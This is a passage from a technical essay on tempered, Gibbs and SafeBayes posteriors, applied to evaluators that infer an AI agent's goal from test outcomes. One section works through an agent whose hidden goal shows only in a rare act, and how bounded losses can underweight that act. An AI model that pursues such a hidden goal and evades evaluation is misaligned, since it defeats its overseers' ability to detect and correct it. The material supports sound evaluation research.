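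The delay is more useful when one of the hypotheses is better than the other, as with 0.42 and 0.6. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of being more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis peaks at about 15%, after roughly 600 tests. With η = 0.1, it peaks at about 0.07%, after roughly 6,000 tests. By the time the tempered log-odds are large enough for 99% confidence, the data nearly always favor the better hypothesis. But the evaluator has to wait ten times as long to become sure of the better one.

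Tempering shrinks the lead of one hypothesis over another but does not change which is ahead. After 1,000 tests, the worse hypothesis leads in 25% of data sets at any positive η.

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) considers two wrong models that fit almost equally well. It proves that, in large samples, the probability that the posterior concentrates on the better one depends on the average log-likelihood ratio divided by its standard deviation. If that quotient is 2, the posterior concentrates on the worse model about one time in 50. A fixed η doesn't change this error rate, because it multiplies the average and the standard deviation equally. This is consistent with the benefit in the last example, because Huggins and Miller hold the quotient constant as the data grow, which means that the models become harder to tell apart. For a given pair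 of models, the quotient grows with √n, so waiting for more data makes the error less likely.

Huggins and Miller recommend a different remedy, bagging, which computes the posterior on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results. When two models are equally good and each resample is as large as the original data set, the averaged probability of either model is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With sufficiently small resamples, it goes to 0.5. If the quotient is 2, the averaged probability of the better model falls below 0.1 in only about 7 of 100,000 data sets. The method usually requires about 100 posteriors, which takes little computation for a short list of goals, but the theory assumes independent data, and tests chosen in response to earlier outcomes are not independent.

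The coarsened posterior also avoids polarization, because its η shrinks like 1/n. For the button-pressing agent with m = 100, the log-odds between 0.4 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats after 10,000 tests, so the posterior probability of each is usually between 0.4 and 0.6. But the evaluator can no longer become certain, however many tests it runs. Between 0.42 and 0.6, for example, the coarsened log-odds settle at 0.74 nats, or odds of about 2 to 1.

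Nachman and Thaler get a similar limit from the data. They divide the log-likelihood by a measure of how badly the best-fitting model fits, which is about 1 for a correct model and grows in proportion to n for a wrong one. For the earlier example of 520 presses in 1,000, Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the hypothesis 0.6 is 80²/240 = 26.7. Dividing by 26.7 sets η to 0.0375 and lowers the odds in favor of 0.6 over 0.4 from 11 million:1 to less than 2:1.

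### A wider posterior around the same answer

An evaluator might estimate the agent's press rate directly, as a number between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between two hypotheses. Avella Medina and colleagues prove that, for this kind of problem, the power posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting estimate as the data grow. The result requires that η is fixed, the likelihood is smooth, and the posterior narrows around the best-fitting value at the usual rate. The normal distribution's variance is 1/η times the ordinary variance, and its center does not depend on η.

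With 520 presses in 1,000 tests and a flat prior, the ordinary posterior is centered on 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.016. Tempering with η = 0.25 doubles the standard deviation to 0.032 but doesn't move the center. If the estimate is off because the model is wrong, tempering doesn't correct it. The tempered posterior still narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so it will eventually exclude the truth as n grows.

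Even the posterior's width is hard to get right when there are several parameters. Coverage is the share of repeated uses in which a credible set contains the best-fitting value, and Wu and Martin explain that a wrong model can put it arbitrarily far from the stated level. The assumed model determines the posterior's width, but the real process determines how much the estimates vary. With one parameter, some η makes the two agree, as η = 1/4 did in Nachman and Thaler's example. With several, one parameter may need an η of 0.2 and another an η of 2, but the evaluator can choose only one η.

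Predictions change even less. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that, once the posterior has concentrated, all values of η within a fixed positive range give practically the same predictions. If the agent acts 70% of the time and the best-fitting hypothesis gives 80%, both the ordinary and the tempered evaluator end up predicting 80%. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering cannot repair the miscalibration that a wrong model causes. However, they found that η can matter in small samples, in some cases even with 100 observations, and an evaluator whose tests need a lot of resources may never have more than that.

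Tempering doesn't protect the evaluator from an unrepresentative mix of tests either. In the earlier example with tests A and B, it multiplies the average change in log odds from each test by η, so the changes still cancel when about 66% of the tests are type A. With η = 0.1, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests ends up, on average, favoring H1 by about 400 to 1 if 80% of the tests are type A, but favoring H2 by more than 1,000 to 1 if they are split evenly.

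The same is true of the CoinRun evaluator who estimates the accidental pick-up rate at 5%. With η = 0.1, the odds in favor of the wrong goal after 20 levels are about 3 to 1 instead of more than 40,000 to 1, but they reach 40,000 to 1 after 200 levels. Tempering helps here only if the evaluator uses the extra time to run a test that separates the goals better, or to notice that the agent's pick-up rate matches neither hypothesis.

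### When tempering changes the ranking

If each hypothesis assigns a fixed probability to each outcome, tempering doesn't change how the hypotheses rank by likelihood. It can change how they rank by posterior probability, because a weaker likelihood gives the prior more influence. Suppose the evaluator starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the agent has the goal its designers intended, then sees an outcome that favors another goal by 19 to 1. Bayes' rule puts the other goal ahead by 1.9 to 1, but tempering with η = 0.5 leaves the intended goal ahead by 2.3 to 1. An evaluator who tempers to be cautious may therefore be slower to give up the assumption that the agent has the intended goal.

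Tempering can change even the ranking of hypotheses by likelihood if a hypothesis leaves a quantity unspecified, such as how reliably the agent pursues its goal. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that the power posterior raises the likelihood to the power η for each value of that quantity before averaging over the values. This generally gives a different result from averaging first and then tempering.

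For example, suppose hypothesis A says that the agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.9 or 0.5, with equal prior weight, and hypothesis B says 0.83. The agent succeeds ten times in ten. The average likelihood under A is (0.9¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰)/2 = 0.175, and under B it is 0.83¹⁰ = 0.155, so A is ahead. With η = 0.5, A gets (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2 = 0.311 and B gets 0.83⁵ = 0.394, so B is ahead. Tempering makes it harder for A's better-fitting probability, 0.9, to make up for the worse one, 0.5. This puts goals with an unknown noise level at a disadvantage against goals with a fixed one, although the noise level may have nothing to do with which goal the agent has.

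### Tempering and assuming a noisier agent

In the simplest case, lowering η has the same effect as assuming a noisier agent, though this does not hold in general. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, each hypothesis predicts a different one, and the evaluator assumes that the agent does the unexpected thing 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Setting η = 0.5 reduces it to 3, the same ratio as for an agent that does the unexpected thing 25% of the time (0.75/0.25 = 3).

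Both evaluators have the same posterior, but they expect different behavior. If the agent has the hypothesized goal, the evaluator who tempers the likelihood still expects it to do the unexpected thing 10% of the time, while the evaluator who assumes a noisier agent expects 25%. An evaluator can check either figure against the agent's record.

In general, even the posteriors differ between tempering the likelihood and assuming a noisier agent. The Boltzmann rule gives an action the probability exp(β × value)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions. Raising this to the power η gives exp(ηβ × value)/Z^η. A noisier agent, with ηβ in place of β, has the same numerator, but its denominator is the sum of exp(ηβ × value) over all available actions. The posteriors match only if the ratio of the two denominators is the same for every hypothesis, as it was in the example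 with two outcomes.

It can be large enough to reverse the direction of the evidence. Suppose an agent can pick one of ten objects. Goal A assigns a value of 2 to the coin, 1 to the gem and 0 to each of the other eight objects. Goal B values all ten objects equally, so the agent picks each with probability 0.1. Let exp(β) = 16, and suppose the agent picks the gem.

| Treatment of the likelihood | Coin under A | Gem under A | Effect of picking the gem |
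|---|---|---|---|
| Original β, η = 1 | 0.914 | 0.057 | 0.56 nats toward B |
| Original β, η = 0.5 | 0.914 | 0.057 | 0.28 nats toward B |
| β halved, η = 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.36 nats toward A |

If the agent is reliable, picking the second-best object is evidence against goal A, and tempering halves that evidence. If the agent is noisy, it will often pick the second-best object, so the same choice is evidence for goal A. An evaluator who believes the agent is noisier than expected should therefore lower β. Tempering suits an evaluator who suspects the likelihood is wrong but can't say how.

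For regression, Grünwald and van Ommen similarly point out that η and 1/variance are interchangeable in the exponent of the formula for normally distributed errors, but not in the factor in front of it. If the variance is fixed, this factor is the same for every candidate line and cancels. Raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000, as Sloman and colleagues did in their regression experiment, then has the same effect on the posterior for the line as setting η = 0.01, if the prior is unchanged. If the analyst also estimates the variance, the factor no longer cancels.

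### Outcomes that a hypothesis rules out

Suppose that under one hypothesis the agent always takes a coin within reach, so any other behavior has probability 0. If the agent passes up a single coin, the likelihood of the hypothesis is 0. Tempering cannot change this, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0, and the likelihood stays at 0 even if the agent takes the next thousand coins. If every hypothesis gives probability 0 to something the agent did, all the likelihoods are 0 and the posterior is undefined.

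The Boltzmann rule produces zero probabilities in the limit of a perfectly reliable agent. When probabilities are small but positive, tempering makes a great difference. Suppose one hypothesis gave the observed outcome a probability of 0.001 and another gave it a probability of 1. Without tempering, the first hypothesis's odds against the second are divided by 1,000. With η = 0.1, they are divided by only about 2.

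The coarsened posterior also rules out any hypothesis that gives zero probability to an observed outcome. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to such a hypothesis is infinite, so no amount of allowed corruption is enough to keep the hypothesis. Miller and Dunson's general method permits other distances between data sets, some of which stay finite, but using them no longer gives a power posterior.

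An evaluator can avoid likelihoods of zero by adding a small probability that the agent acts at random, but that probability then determines how much a single surprising outcome counts against a goal. On a test with two outcomes, a 1% chance of acting at random gives the excluded outcome a probability of 0.005 and a log-loss of 5.3 nats. If the chance is so small that the excluded outcome has a probability of one in a million, the log-loss is 13.8 nats. Tempering scales down both losses but doesn't cap them. To limit how much one outcome can count against a goal, the evaluator has to replace the log-loss with a different measure of fit.

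## Gibbs posteriors: replacing the likelihood with a loss

The Gibbs posterior lets the evaluator choose how to measure fit. A loss is a number for how badly a hypothesis did on an outcome, and the update is

posterior ∝ prior × exp(−η × total loss).

In terms of log-odds:

log-odds of A over B after the test = log-odds before + η × (loss of B − loss of A)

If the loss is the log-loss, exp(−η × loss) is the likelihood raised to the power η, so the power posterior is one kind of Gibbs posterior. *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods* (2021) describes ordinary Bayesian updating as an implicit commitment to the log-loss.

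### Why the formula is exponential

Many formulas would lower the probability of hypotheses with large losses, but Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) argue in *A general framework for updating belief distributions* that only the exponential one is acceptable. Their main requirement is coherence, meaning that updating on one batch of tests and then on a second must give the same posterior as updating on both at once.

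Most formulas for updating on a loss give different results depending on whether the tests are processed one at a time or together. Suppose a rule divides the odds of A over B by 1 + d, where d is A's loss minus B's. If d is 1 in each of two tests, updating after each test divides the odds by 4 in total, but updating once on the combined loss divides them by 3. The exponential rule with η = 1 divides them by e² either way.

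The other requirements are milder. Ruling out some hypotheses before the update must give the same result as ruling them out afterward. A larger loss must mean a smaller posterior probability. If all hypotheses have the same loss, the update must leave their probabilities unchanged, and adding a constant to every loss must not change the posterior.

For three goals A, B and C, the argument can go like this. The new odds between two goals cannot depend on the third, and they depend on the two losses only through their difference d. The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If A and B have the same loss, the odds between them don't change, so doubling the old odds of A over B doubles the new odds of A over C. The update must therefore multiply the old odds by some factor g(d). Coherence requires g(d₁ + d₂) = g(d₁) × g(d₂), and the only functions that satisfy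 this and fall as d grows have the form g(d) = exp(−η × d), where the argument leaves η undetermined.

The 2016 theorem covers finite lists of hypotheses, which is enough for goal testing. *On general Bayesian inference using loss functions* (Bissiri and Walker, 2019) extends it to hypotheses indexed by real numbers.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the formula a second way. They score every distribution over the hypotheses by its average loss plus 1/η times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. The Gibbs posterior has the lowest score, so it is a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior.

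Some cautious updates in use are not coherent. The coarsened posterior is one, because its η depends on the number of tests. With m = 100, two batches of 50 tests each get η = 0.67 and count as 67 tests in total, but a single batch of 100 gets η = 0.5 and counts as 50. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, note a similar failure for losses that compare a hypothesis with an estimate of the real behavior, since the estimate changes when batches are pooled. An evaluator can still use such updates by recomputing the posterior from the full record after each test, which takes little work for a short list.

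### Losses for an agent's choices

Jewson and colleagues object to the log-loss because it depends heavily on the probabilities of rare events, which are the hardest to estimate. Three other losses suit an agent that chooses among a few actions.

The simplest loss is disagreement, which is 0 if the agent takes the most probable action under the hypothesis and 1 otherwise. It ignores how probable that action was, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that always assign the highest probability to the same action.

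The Brier score takes confidence into account. It counts the observed action as 1 and every other action as 0, and adds up the squared differences between these numbers and the hypothesis's probabilities. The total is never more than 2.

The density-power loss has an adjustable setting α > 0. If p is the probability of each action under the hypothesis, the loss is

(1/(1 + α)) × (sum of p^(1+α) over all actions) − (1/α) × p(observed action)^α.

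Adding a constant makes the loss 0 for a perfect prediction and at most 1/α otherwise, so α controls how much a single action can count against a goal. At α = 1 the loss is half the Brier score, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the log-loss.

The table gives the losses on a test with two possible actions.

| Probability given to the observed action | Log-loss | Log-loss × 0.5 | Density-power, α = 0.5 | Brier score | Disagreement |
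|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 3.45 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 6.91 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |

Unlike the log-loss, tempered or not, the other three losses hardly change between the last two rows. They also stay finite when a hypothesis gives the action zero probability, so one surprising action cannot permanently eliminate a goal.

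Barlas and colleagues, who choose tests with Gibbs posteriors, mostly use a different loss, weighted score matching. It depends on how steeply the log-probability rises or falls as the outcome changes slightly, and it gives less weight to outlying outcomes. The outcomes must therefore vary continuously, as a drug concentration does, and an agent's choice between a coin and a gem does not. Barlas and colleagues could not use score matching in their experiment on choices between baskets of goods, so they used a power posterior instead. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) constructs a version for discrete outcomes, but it is meant for models whose probabilities are too hard to normalize, which is not a problem with a handful of actions.

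### What η changes and what the loss changes

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a coin and a gem. Goal A, "collect coins", assigns probability 0.999 to the agent taking the coin. Goal B, "collect shiny things, preferably coins", assigns it 0.8. The agent takes the coin 95% of the time, so both hypotheses are wrong.

Under the log-loss, each coin moves the log-odds toward A by log(0.999/0.8) = 0.222 nats, and each gem moves them toward B by log(0.2/0.001) = 5.3 nats, so it takes about 24 coins to offset one gem. Tempering shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Under the Brier score with η = 1, a coin moves the log-odds by 0.080 and a gem by 0.716, so 9 coins are enough.

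| Update | Average log-odds of A over B after 200 tests |
|---|---|
| Log-loss, η = 1 | −10.8 |
| Log-loss, η = 0.5 | −5.4 |
| Brier score, η = 1 | +8.0 |
| Brier score, η = 0.5 | +4.0 |

The loss determines which goal the evaluator becomes certain of, and η determines how fast. The log-loss favors goal A if the agent takes the gem in less than 4% of tests, while the Brier score favors A at rates up to 10%. Between 4% and 10%, the two losses lead to different goals, however many tests the evaluator runs.

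This can happen only because neither hypothesis is right. The log-loss and the Brier score are both proper, meaning that the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss. If one hypothesis on the list were correct, both losses would lead to it. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the general point that when the model is wrong, different losses can lead to different conclusions from the same data and model.

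Which goal should count as better depends on what the evaluator will do with the answer. Jewson and colleagues mention a result that favors A. If a hypothesis's probability for every event is within ε of the truth, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then acting on the hypothesis loses at most 2ε in expected utility. A is off by 0.049 and B by 0.15, so the maximum losses are about 0.10 and 0.30. But if taking a gem is dangerous, an evaluator may prefer B, which predicts gems too often, to A, which predicts one in a thousand when the real rate is one in twenty.

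A bounded loss does not always prevent false certainty. For the agent that presses a button half the time, each test moves the log-odds between the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 by 0.40 under the Brier score and 0.405 under the log-loss, so the posterior drifts to 0 or 1 almost exactly as before. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) notes that Gibbs posteriors can be overconfident when the model is wrong, and discusses an alternative that scores the predictions of the whole mixture of hypotheses. This alternative posterior need not settle on a single hypothesis, so in the button example it could keep the even weights that predict the agent correctly.

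Changing the loss also makes η harder to interpret. Probabilities have to sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the log-loss, but nothing similar fixes the scale of other losses. Jewson and colleagues argue that η = 1 is still a natural choice if the loss comes from the standard form of a well-defined divergence. But the density-power formula at α = 1 gives half the usual Brier score. After 200 coin-or-gem tests, the usual score gives odds of about 3,100 to 1 for A, and the halved one gives 56 to 1. So the evaluator needs another way to set η, such as calibrating it on data.

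### A belief or a decision rule

Suppose an evaluator reports 90% on goal H1. If every hypothesis on the list is false, this cannot be the probability that H1 is true. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), the philosopher Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem. It arises for ordinary Bayesian updating too. Niiniluoto (2021) describes Vassend's two solutions, which interpret the 90% either as a degree of belief that H1 is the closest to the truth or as a probability conditional on the false supposition that one of the hypotheses is true.

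Bissiri and colleagues take a view close to the first. They call the Gibbs posterior a "valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty" about which hypothesis has the lowest expected loss. On this reading, the evaluator is 90% sure that H1 would have the lowest average loss if the same mix of tests continued forever. Jewson and colleagues accept that someone who updates this way must be willing to bet at the posterior odds.

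McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, disagree. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary conditional belief only if some set of likelihoods would have produced the same posterior for every possible outcome. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, a rule for choosing at random among the hypotheses. "90% on H1" then means that the evaluator, if forced to act on one goal, would pick H1 with probability 0.9. The prior becomes a default rule and need not express a belief. Multiplying the 90% by the harm H1 would cause also doesn't give the expected harm.

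The coin-or-gem example shows when the difference matters. With only goals A and B on the list, the Brier update at η = 1 is identical to Bayes' rule for someone who thinks A gives the coin a probability of 0.93 and B gives it 0.86, so it qualifies as a belief, though not one based on the probabilities the evaluator wrote down. If a goal C that gives each object 0.5 is added, C's likelihoods would have to be 0.57 and 0.31 to reproduce the Brier update. These sum to 0.87 rather than 1, so no set of likelihoods works. The log-loss at η = 0.5 fails on the same list, with a sum of 0.88, so power posteriors can also be decision posteriors.

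(McAlinn and Takanashi also offer a shortcut: add up exp(−η × loss) over all outcomes and check whether every hypothesis has the same total. A list that passes does give an ordinary belief, but one that fails may still do so, because the shortcut leaves out a factor that depends only on the outcome, which their theorem allows. A and B fail the shortcut under the Brier score.)

The coherence argument shows how beliefs should change if a rule of this kind exists, but not how often those beliefs will be right. Bayes' rule is coherent, yet in the button example with 0.42 and 0.6 it sometimes put nearly all the probability on the worse hypothesis. Someone who bet at those odds would lose heavily, so the belief reading is useful only if η has been set so that betting at the posterior odds is reasonable. The decision reading also needs an extra assumption. As McAlinn and Takanashi show, someone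 who maximizes expected utility over random choices would simply pick the hypothesis with the lowest loss. To justify spreading the probability, they assume that the evaluator is also penalized for departing from the default rule.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) considers a third option, which scales the numbers so that the best hypothesis gets 1. A 90/10 posterior becomes 1 for H1 and 0.11 for the other hypothesis. The scaled numbers measure how plausible each goal remains rather than how likely it is.

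McAlinn and Takanashi recommend that analysts report the loss and its scale, the value of η and how they chose it, and whether they mean the result as a belief or a decision rule. If an evaluator reports these, readers at least know what the 90% refers to.

### When the surprising act is the important one

Under a bounded loss, a very surprising act counts little more than a moderately surprising one. This helps if the act was an accident to which the noise model gave too low a probability, but the act may instead be the only visible sign of a hidden goal, in which case the loss gives it too little weight.

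Suppose an evaluator starts with odds of 100 to 1 that an agent has the intended goal rather than a particular hidden one. The two goals predict the same behavior in ordinary tests. In one unusual test, the agent does something that has probability 0.001 under the intended goal and 0.9 under the hidden one.

| Update | Factor in favor of the hidden goal | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss, η = 1 | 900 | 9 to 1 for the hidden goal |
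| Log-loss, η = 0.5 | 30 | 3.3 to 1 for the intended goal |
| Brier score, η = 1 | 7.2 | 14 to 1 for the intended goal |

The Brier result would be practically the same if the act had a probability of one in a billion under the intended goal. Jewson and colleagues describe the general drawback, which is that all hypotheses that fit badly enough have nearly the same loss. Their relative weights then depend on the prior, and it takes more data to overcome a poor one. In goal testing, the prior often favors the goal the designers intended.

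Raising η does not solve this. The Brier score would need η = 3.4 to match the factor of 900, and every routine test would then count 3.4 times as much. But the factor of 900 is only as reliable as the assumed accident rate of 0.001. If the true rate is 1 in 50, the factor should be 45, and the intended goal should still be ahead by about 2 to 1.

Repeating the test can separate the two explanations. An accident with a probability of 0.001, or even 0.02, is unlikely to happen three times in a row. If the act occurs three times, the Brier score favors the hidden goal by almost 4 to 1. A bounded loss therefore causes the most trouble when the evaluator cannot repeat the revealing situation. When they can, they should rerun any test in which the leading goal gave the observed act a very low probability, because the act may barely change the posterior.

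## SafeBayes and the conditions for a safe learning rate

The learning rate determines how cautious a power posterior or Gibbs posterior is, and so far the evaluator has had to choose it by judgment. Peter Grünwald's *The Safe Bayesian* (2012) proposes an algorithm that chooses it from the data. The theory behind the algorithm also gives a condition under which false certainty is provably rare, and for a short list of goals this condition is more useful than the algorithm.

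### Scoring each learning rate

SafeBayes judges a learning rate by how well its posterior would have predicted the data, one observation at a time:

1. Choose a grid of rates. Grünwald and van Ommen use 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8), which makes 25 values.
2. For each rate, go through the outcomes in order. Before each outcome, compute the power posterior from the earlier outcomes only.
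3. Calculate every hypothesis's log-loss on the new outcome, and average these log-losses using the posterior probabilities as weights.
4. Add up the averages over all outcomes. Keep the rate with the smallest sum, or the largest such rate if there is a tie.

Suppose an evaluator runs the ledge test three times with only "seek the coin" and "run right" on the list, starts at even odds, and compares η = 1 with η = 0.25. As before, a fetched coin has probability 0.95 under "seek the coin" and 0.05 under "run right".

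| Outcomes in order | Sum for η = 1 (nats) | Sum for η = 0.25 (nats) | Chosen η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, fetch, fetch | 1.78 | 3.13 | 1 |
| Fetch, fetch, ignore | 4.71 | 4.97 | 1 |
| Fetch, ignore, fetch | 5.90 | 5.09 | 0.25 |

If the agent is consistent, the posterior that updates faster has the lower sum. In the third row, the evaluator with η = 1 is 95% sure of the coin after one test, and the second outcome adds 2.85 nats to the sum. With η = 0.25, the evaluator is only 68% sure, and the same outcome adds 2.04 nats.

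The last two rows contain the same outcomes in a different order, yet SafeBayes chooses different rates. Grünwald and van Ommen call this order dependence the method's one major disadvantage. SafeBayes is also slow for large models because it must recompute the posterior for every combination of rate and data point, as Rodemann, Augustin and de Heide point out in *Interpreting Generalized Bayesian Inference by Generalized Bayesian Inference*. With five goals and a few hundred tests, it runs in well under a second.

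### Averaging before or after the logarithm

In step 3, a Bayesian would normally average the hypotheses' probabilities instead and then take the log-loss of that average. At η = 1, the sum of these log-losses is the negative log marginal likelihood, the standard Bayesian score for comparing models. Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing η with this score and found that it fails when the model is wrong.

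The agent that presses a button half the time shows why. Suppose the two hypotheses are that it presses with probability 0.42 or 0.6. An evaluator who gives each hypothesis a weight of one half predicts a press with probability 0.51 and has an average log-loss of 0.693 nats. The better hypothesis, 0.42, has an average log-loss of 0.706. The usual score therefore favors never deciding between the hypotheses, and in the long run the smallest η on the grid scores best. SafeBayes gives the undecided evaluator the average of the two hypotheses' log-losses, 0.710, so settling on 0.42 scores better.

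The difference between the two ways of averaging is the mixability gap:

gap = average of the log-losses − log-loss of the average probability

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if all hypotheses with nonzero posterior probability gave the outcome the same probability. A large gap means that the posterior still contains hypotheses that give the next outcome very different probabilities.

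An evaluator who believes the list contains the true hypothesis should expect the gap to vanish quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that, if one of the hypotheses is true and some technical conditions hold, the expected gap on the n-th observation is very probably no more than a constant times (log n)/n. For the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, if the agent really presses with probability 0.6, the gaps at η = 1 add up to about 0.7 nats on average, however many tests the evaluator runs. If the agent presses half the time, neither hypothesis is true, and the gaps add up to about 4.5 nats after 1,000 tests and 50 after 100,000. The posterior is still usually near 0 or 1 in this case, but the favored hypothesis keeps changing, and the posterior passes through intermediate values each time. The evaluator can therefore detect the problem from the total gap, but usually not from the current posterior.

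A mixture of hypotheses can predict better than the best hypothesis on the list. Grünwald calls this hypercompression, because a better predictor can encode data in fewer bits. If the evaluator's assumptions are right, the mixture should almost never win by a large margin. Suppose someone draws a hypothesis from the prior and generates data from it. The probability that the mixture's total log-loss is lower than that hypothesis's by K nats or more is at most exp(−K). A lead of 10 nats or more should therefore occur less than once in 20,000 data sets.

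### Half the points at zero

Grünwald and van Ommen's main evidence for SafeBayes comes from regression, where an analyst fits a curve to points (x, y). In their simplest example, the true curve is the flat line y = 0. They toss a coin for each point. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. If it lands tails, x and y are both exactly 0.

The analyst considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. That assumption is wrong, since the points at (0, 0) have no noise. The flat line is still among the candidates and has the smallest expected log-loss. One would expect the extra points to help, because they lie exactly on the correct curve.

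Ordinary Bayesian updating gives most of the probability to complicated polynomials, and to still more complicated ones as data come in. With 100 points, its curve swings away from zero almost everywhere except near x = 0. SafeBayes picks an η of about 0.4 on the same data and produces a nearly flat curve. If the analyst deletes the points at (0, 0), ordinary updating works well too.

The cause is hypercompression. The complicated polynomials differ at most values of x but agree at x = 0, where the data constrain them. Their mixture therefore predicts y very precisely at x = 0 and less precisely elsewhere, which no single polynomial on the list can do. About half the points are at x = 0, and the mixture gains more there than it loses on the others. In the 2017 version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen describe this as a posterior made up of distributions much further from the truth than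 their average is. In one run of a related experiment, the mixture was ahead of the best single hypothesis by more than 30 nats after about 90 points, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10 trillion under the analyst's own assumptions.

In that related experiment, only four of up to 50 or 100 predictors affect y, and half the points are again uninformative. Over the first 100 points, the squared error of ordinary updating averages about three times that of the best model. The posterior also overstates its accuracy. Ordinary updating recovers with enough data, but takes much longer with 100 predictors than with 50. SafeBayes needs about twice as many points as it does when the model is correct, which is reasonable since half of them carry no information. When the model is correct, SafeBayes does slightly worse than ordinary updating.

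Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose this example to be hard for Bayes and that anyone who plotted the data would notice the pile of identical points. They also mention a 2013 thesis by Jansen, who tried a related method on several real data sets and found that ordinary updating did somewhat better on most of them. The method was a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes that also failed in their own experiment, so they do not regard this as a real test.

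de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, extended the evidence to other models. They repeated the half-at-zero experiment with waves instead of polynomials and with a prior that strongly favors coefficients near zero, known as the Bayesian lasso. The prior should have protected the analyst, since the correct coefficients are all zero, but ordinary updating still fitted the noise. An η of 0.25 worked very well.

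They also tested SafeBayes on two real data sets. It reduced the lasso's mean squared prediction error from 6.16 to 6.04 (2%) for daily maximum temperatures in Seattle, and from 1,201 to 1,142 (5%) for nitrogen dioxide levels in London. These improvements are much smaller than those in the constructed examples.

Another of their experiments is closer to goal testing because each outcome is one of two labels. Ordinary logistic regression predicted substantially worse than the same model with η = 0.125. But the labels are 50:50 whatever the features are, and a logistic model with all coefficients at zero predicts exactly that. So one of the hypotheses is correct, and the prior is centered on it. A smaller η helps here by giving more weight to a prior that happens to be right, so the result isn't evidence that it helps when every hypothesis is wrong.

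### The central condition

How small η has to be depends on how the agent really behaves. Let "best" be the best-fitting hypothesis. The central condition holds at a given η if, for every hypothesis h on the list,

the expected value of [ P(outcome | h) / P(outcome | best) ]^η is at most 1.

The expectation is over the agent's real behavior. The quantity in brackets is the likelihood ratio, so the condition requires that the tempered odds against the best hypothesis do not grow on average. If the condition holds at some η, it also holds at every smaller positive η.

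When the best hypothesis is exactly right, the condition holds at η = 1. Suppose the agent presses with probability 0.42, and the probability is 0.6 under the rival hypothesis. The expected likelihood ratio is 0.42 × (0.6/0.42) + 0.58 × (0.4/0.58) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the rival's probabilities, which sum to 1.

If the agent presses half the time, they no longer cancel. For the hypotheses 0.42 and 0.6, the expected value is

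0.5 × (0.6/0.42)^η + 0.5 × (0.4/0.58)^η.

At η = 1 this is 1.06, so the condition fails. At η = 0.1 it is 0.99992, and it reaches 1 at η = 0.112.

| Agent's press rate | Hypotheses (best one first) | Largest η that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 and 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 and 0.4 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 and 0.6 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.6 (tied) | none |

In the last row, the expected value is (1.5^η + 1.5^(−η))/2, which is more than 1 for every positive η. When two hypotheses are equally good and disagree, no amount of tempering is enough unless η is 0, which means learning nothing from the data.

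In the second and third rows, the best hypothesis has the same average advantage over its rival, 0.0074 nats per test, but the limits differ by a factor of about 80. For small steps, the limit is roughly

2 × (average advantage) / (variance of the log-likelihood ratio).

The variance is 0.133 when the rival is 0.6, which is on the other side of the truth, and only 0.0017 when the rival is 0.4. For a list of several goals, the limit for the whole list is the lowest limit among the rivals.

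de Heide and colleagues prove a similar rule for estimating the mean of normally distributed data. The condition then holds exactly when η is at most the assumed variance divided by the real variance. In Nachman and Thaler's two examples, this gives 1/4 and 4, the same values of η that corrected the widths of the intervals.

De Heide and colleagues also recall a theorem by Grünwald and Nishant Mehta. If the central condition holds at some rate, the posterior at any lower positive rate concentrates around the best hypothesis, provided that the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near it. De Heide and colleagues then show that a wide class of regression models satisfies the condition at some positive rate, even if the assumed noise is badly wrong. They assume, among other things, that the model contains the correct average outcome for every input. Under this assumption, the noise can still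 be wrong when outcomes are temperatures, but not when there are only two outcomes, because the average then determines the whole distribution. A goal hypothesis that gives the correct average on every two-outcome test is therefore correct. De Heide and colleagues suspect that the condition also holds in many cases where the averages are wrong, as it does for 0.42 and 0.6, but their theorem does not cover those cases.

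### Limiting the chance of false certainty

The central condition leads to a bound on false certainty with little mathematics. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds between the best hypothesis and one rival, and let M be the tempered odds of the rival over the best. M starts at 1, and under the central condition its expected value after the next test is never more than its current value. This makes M a nonnegative supermartingale.

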